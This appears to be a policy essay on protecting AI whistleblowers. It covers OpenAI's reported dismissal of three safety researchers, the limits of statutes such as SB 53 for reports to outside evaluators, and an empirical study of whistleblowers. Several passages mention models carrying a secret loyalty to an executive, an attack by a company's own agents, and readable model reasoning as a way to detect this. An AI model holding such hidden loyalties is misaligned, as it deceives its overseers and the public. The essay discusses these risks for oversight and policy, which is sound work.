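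OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On October 9 it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not publish the details or connect the dismissals with METR.

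Forlini (2026) reports fuller accounts from the three in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, but never in writing, that the reason for his dismissal was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the mailbox for recruiting, and the IT department had not finished removing that access after she asked it to.

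*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, adds Wang's statement that she opened the email by accident and reported this within minutes. It also includes Balesni's account that he had been working with OpenAI's executives and board on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning understandable to people. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He also said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

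That work has some bearing on secret loyalties. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer who can read it might notice a model weighing the chief executive's interests. If developers move to models whose reasoning nobody can follow, that evidence will disappear.

On October 8 the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of the company's advisory bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology publication that had written about the subject on September 1. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting what outside auditors could see.

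The public cannot judge between these accounts. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that AI companies alone currently decide what people learn about their safety incidents. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that late in October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. He was not required to answer their letter, though a committee with the power to demand documents could compel an answer.

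### What the three would have to prove

OpenAI can generally dismiss staff without proving misconduct, and a loss of trust is a lawful reason even if it is based on a mistake. To win a whistleblower case, the researchers would first have to show that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal. At least Korbak and Balesni were probably covered employees under SB 53 if they worked in California, because investigating an attack by the company's own agents is part of addressing serious risks.

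The employees' public defence could make it harder for them to claim whistleblower protection. They say they never dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". That is a good answer to an accusation of leaking, but an employee who only passed on information as the job required may not have reported any wrongdoing. Section 1102.5 protects reports made as part of someone's job only if they reveal a violation of law.

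The researchers would therefore need to identify a specific warning they gave. If Korbak had told his manager that OpenAI was withholding something from METR that its published safety framework required it to share, he would have reported a possible violation of SB 53 to a protected recipient. If Balesni had warned executives that a model whose reasoning nobody could follow created a catastrophic risk, his warning could qualify even if OpenAI had broken no rule, although the risk would have to meet SB 53's high threshold of harm. Neither man is known to have given such a warning, and their published accounts focus on their dealings with outsiders.

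If they could identify one, OpenAI would have to produce its evidence. Judges often treat a changing explanation as a sign that an employer is hiding its real motive. Korbak's lawyer could contrast what the company told Korbak in private with its public statement about sensitive information. But the two explanations may describe the same conduct, since giving METR a document without permission would involve communicating with METR and would also breach an information policy. The case would probably depend on what OpenAI's rules said at the time, what Korbak had been authorised to share and by whom, and whether other employees had done the same without punishment.

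The factual question in Wang's case would be simpler. If records confirm that she asked for her access to be removed and reported the email within minutes, dismissal looks severe, which can suggest another motive. If they show that she opened several messages, the company's account becomes much more credible. Even an unfair dismissal would not violate whistleblower law unless a protected report contributed to it.

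They could also consider suing for defamation, since OpenAI told the public that they had violated clear policies. They would not need to have made a protected disclosure, and OpenAI would probably try to prove that its statement was true. However, California lets a defendant ask a court to dismiss a weak lawsuit over public statements early, and a plaintiff who loses that motion normally pays the defendant's legal fees.

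As of early December, none of the three is known to have sued, filed a complaint or reached a settlement. This is little evidence of how strong their cases are, because an employee usually has a year to complain to California's Labor Commissioner and three years to sue under Section 1102.5, and an arbitration or settlement could stay private.

### Outside evaluators as recipients

American law does not clearly protect an employee who reports wrongdoing, such as a secret loyalty in a model, to an evaluator such as METR. Unlike the officials named in most statutes, an evaluator's staff know how to test models and may already have access to the one in question, which could make them well suited to receive such a report.

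| Law | Protection for a report to an outside evaluator |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | None, because evaluators are not on its list of recipients |
| Section 1102.5 | Almost certainly none, because a private evaluator is neither a public agency nor a colleague |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Possible at a listed company, if the evaluator works for the company and has authority to investigate misconduct |
| Dodd-Frank | None, because it requires a report to the SEC |
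| New York's Section 740 | None, because it covers only supervisors and public bodies |
| Illinois's new AI clause | Perhaps, from 2027, for violations of the state's AI law |
| EU directive | Yes, if the employer has appointed the evaluator to run its reporting channel |
| Federal trade-secret immunity | None, unless the recipient is a lawyer or an official |

Sarbanes-Oxley might protect a report to an evaluator because it refers to a "person working for the employer" who can investigate a problem, while section 1102.5 refers to another "employee" who can do so. A company that engages an evaluator to look for misconduct has arguably given it that role. The argument is weaker if the evaluator insists on its independence and takes no payment from the company. An employee of Anthropic, which is now listed, could make this argument, but an employee of a private company could not.

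An employee may still talk to an evaluator if the company has authorised it, since sharing information with permission does not breach any duty of confidence. The employee is at risk if the company later decides that they said too much.

Companies do have good reasons to control these conversations. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon's cloud business found a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies track which files reviewers open and appoint an employee to coordinate with them. Korbak held much the same role, which is why his dismissal worries people who want more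 outside scrutiny.

The same paper notes that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not mentioned to senior management, and it lists self-censorship as a risk. Both depend on what employees think will happen to them afterwards. If staff at OpenAI believe Korbak's account, they may answer METR's questions as briefly as possible, even if a court would eventually find that the company had a legitimate reason to dismiss him.

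California began to regulate evaluators in September, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which Lau and colleagues describe as frameworks for certifying independent evaluators and registering AI auditors. State certification would help employees identify competent evaluators, but those evaluators would still be private organisations, not government agencies. Legislators could protect disclosures to certified evaluators by adding them to SB 53's list of recipients and requiring them to keep trade secrets confidential. The case for this is stronger than for protecting disclosures to the press, because an evaluator can test a claim without publishing it.

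### The White House accord

Two days before the Journal reported the dismissals, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. The other companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. All six companies committed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. According to Reuters, the White House later said the companies had agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later.

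The accord does not change the legal position of someone like Korbak. Trump called it "morally binding", which means an employee cannot enforce it in court, and none of its four commitments deals with retaliation. An employee who reports to an auditor hired under the accord would be protected only if some other law covered reports to that auditor.

Koch and his co-authors think the dismissals show why voluntary commitments are inadequate. They write that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so. They also point out that OpenAI disclosed the July attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman responded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

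Their argument about disclosure is well supported, but their argument about the dismissals depends on the researchers' version of events, which OpenAI disputes. Their work includes helping AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. Still, they are right that a company can keep a promise to hire an auditor while deciding which employees may speak to that auditor, and about what.

The accord could still have some indirect legal effect. A company that has publicly promised to work with outside auditors will find it harder to convince a jury that an employee committed serious misconduct by answering an auditor's questions. If it told customers that auditors had full access while punishing staff for cooperating, it might also be deceiving those customers, which would give an employee a violation to report. The minimum standards due in January could help more directly by stating that employees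 may speak privately to auditors and that companies may not punish them for it. A company could copy that promise into its employment contracts.

### What the companies promise their staff

Company policies matter most where statutes have gaps, because a company can choose to protect reports of dangers that break no law, or reports made to an evaluator. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In the same month, Anthropic promised in its safety policy an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the executive responsible for the policy.

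The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers in its AI Safety Index of July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Anthropic had not, but still received the best overall grade, a C+, which suggests that the overall grades are a poor guide to how a company treats whistleblowers. A published policy lets outsiders check who would investigate a complaint against the chief executive, but not whether the company follows the policy.

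Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. The dispute at OpenAI concerns the harder question of how a company separates a safety report from a breach of confidentiality. A better policy would list in advance what safety staff may give to evaluators, and would let someone outside management decide disputed cases before a dismissal takes effect.

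### Whether protection makes people speak

All these laws and policies assume that employees who feel safer will report more. There is little direct evidence about this, and Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, note that only a few empirical studies of whistleblowing exist. They chose 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy.

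The researchers spent 90 minutes to three hours reading interviews and press reports on each case, then filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the steps of the report, and what had motivated or deterred the whistleblower. They give many results as ranges because facts were missing. The lower figure assumes that a feature was absent from every unclear case, and the higher that it was present.

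| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Grudge | At least 33% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Fear of retaliation was a deterrent | 43–83% |
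| Doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent | 40–83% |

The last two rows matter most for designing a law. Doubt that a report would lead to action was about as common as fear of punishment. A statute that protects the employee but sends the report to an official who cannot test a model would address only the fear of punishment. Reports also moved steadily towards outside recipients, often from a manager to a regulator or a journalist, which suggests that protecting the employee is not enough.

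Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office pay rewards. Few of the 30 people in the sample had money in mind, but only four had used a procedure that could have paid them. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report. One objection is that rewards attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little harm if the office is good at rejecting them, though it needs enough staff to do so. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and paid awards to 47 people. Another objection is that money may displace moral motives, and experiments on this have produced conflicting results.

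The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers may need a larger share because they risk very well-paid careers. The maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so a reward on the SEC's scale would be at most $300,000. By comparison, Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk when he refused OpenAI's exit agreement. Penalties would have to be far higher for a reward to be attractive.

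The finding on anonymity deserves the least weight. Only four people in the sample sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. But famous whistleblowers are mostly people whose names became known, so a list of them will leave out many who stayed anonymous. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and still recommend anonymous reporting. They also suspect that stress leads people to neglect precautions. In a study they cite, 13 of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers reported health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

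A more basic limitation is that everyone in the sample spoke up and had some success. The sample can show that fear did not stop these people, but not how many others it silenced, so it cannot establish that stronger protection produces more reports. Researchers would need to test that by comparing similar employees with and without protection, including those who kept quiet. The sample also consists of thirty cases, nearly three quarters of them American and none from an AI company, so it cannot show whether AI researchers with valuable shares and many job offers behave like the nuclear engineers and intelligence officers of earlier decades.

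Whistleblower protection can only help if there is a potential witness. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes as one of six ways for states to check each other's compliance with AI rules. They rate these programmes as simple and ready to use, but their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. The same is true inside a company, where an executive has much more to fear from a good whistleblower law if a secret training run requires twenty ordinary engineers rather than two friends.

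### Advice before a report

Beri and Baker also want the office to advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation. No American agency does this for AI employees, so the only help comes from private organisations. AIWI runs a service that lets employees ask independent experts questions anonymously, without sharing confidential material. For example, an engineer could ask whether an innocent training error could produce a model that protects one named person.

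Psst, a non-profit co-founded by Scorah, lets people deposit information in an encrypted digital safe. Its staff can look for similar deposits from others at the same company. That could be particularly useful for exposing a secret loyalty in a model, because one employee may have seen the strange training data while another knows who approved the training run. Several people who come forward together are also harder to identify as the source, or to dismiss, than one person.

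None of these groups is a protected recipient under the main American statutes. Talking to one about general worries carries little legal risk, but showing its staff a confidential document could breach a contract or trade-secret law. The trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to lawyers, so an employee who wants to hand over records should first ask for a lawyer and confirm that the person is acting as one.

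### The company case

Suppose the company engineer's employer has hired an evaluator to test its public model. Judging by what happened in October, the engineer would be making a mistake by going to the evaluator first without written permission to discuss the training run, even though the evaluator is the only outsider who could quickly compare the two versions. The company could dismiss the engineer for mishandling sensitive information, and the engineer might have no protected disclosure to cite in response.

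The engineer should first send a short written report about the bypassed review to the state attorney general or to a manager who was not involved. This would put a clearly protected act on record before any argument about confidentiality began. Reporting to the attorney general would also avoid alerting the two executives. If the evaluator later asked whether the company had changed the model since its last test, the engineer could refer the question to the person authorised to answer it. If the company then answered falsely, that might be a further violation to report.

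The engineer should also expect the company to look for misconduct by the engineer. Wang's dispute began with access to a mailbox that she says she was no longer supposed to have. An engineer who still has access to an executive's files from an earlier project should ask in writing for that access to be removed, and should not search the files for more proof. The training records that the engineer opened as part of the job are already enough to justify an investigation.

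Beri and Baker's cases suggest that an engineer like this one, a well-educated insider in the middle of a large organisation, is a fairly typical whistleblower who would probably act mainly on principle and more likely than not suffer for it. Before reporting, the engineer would be sensible to find a lawyer, save enough for several months without pay, and tell the lawyer where the company keeps the records, in case it dismisses the engineer on the day of the report.
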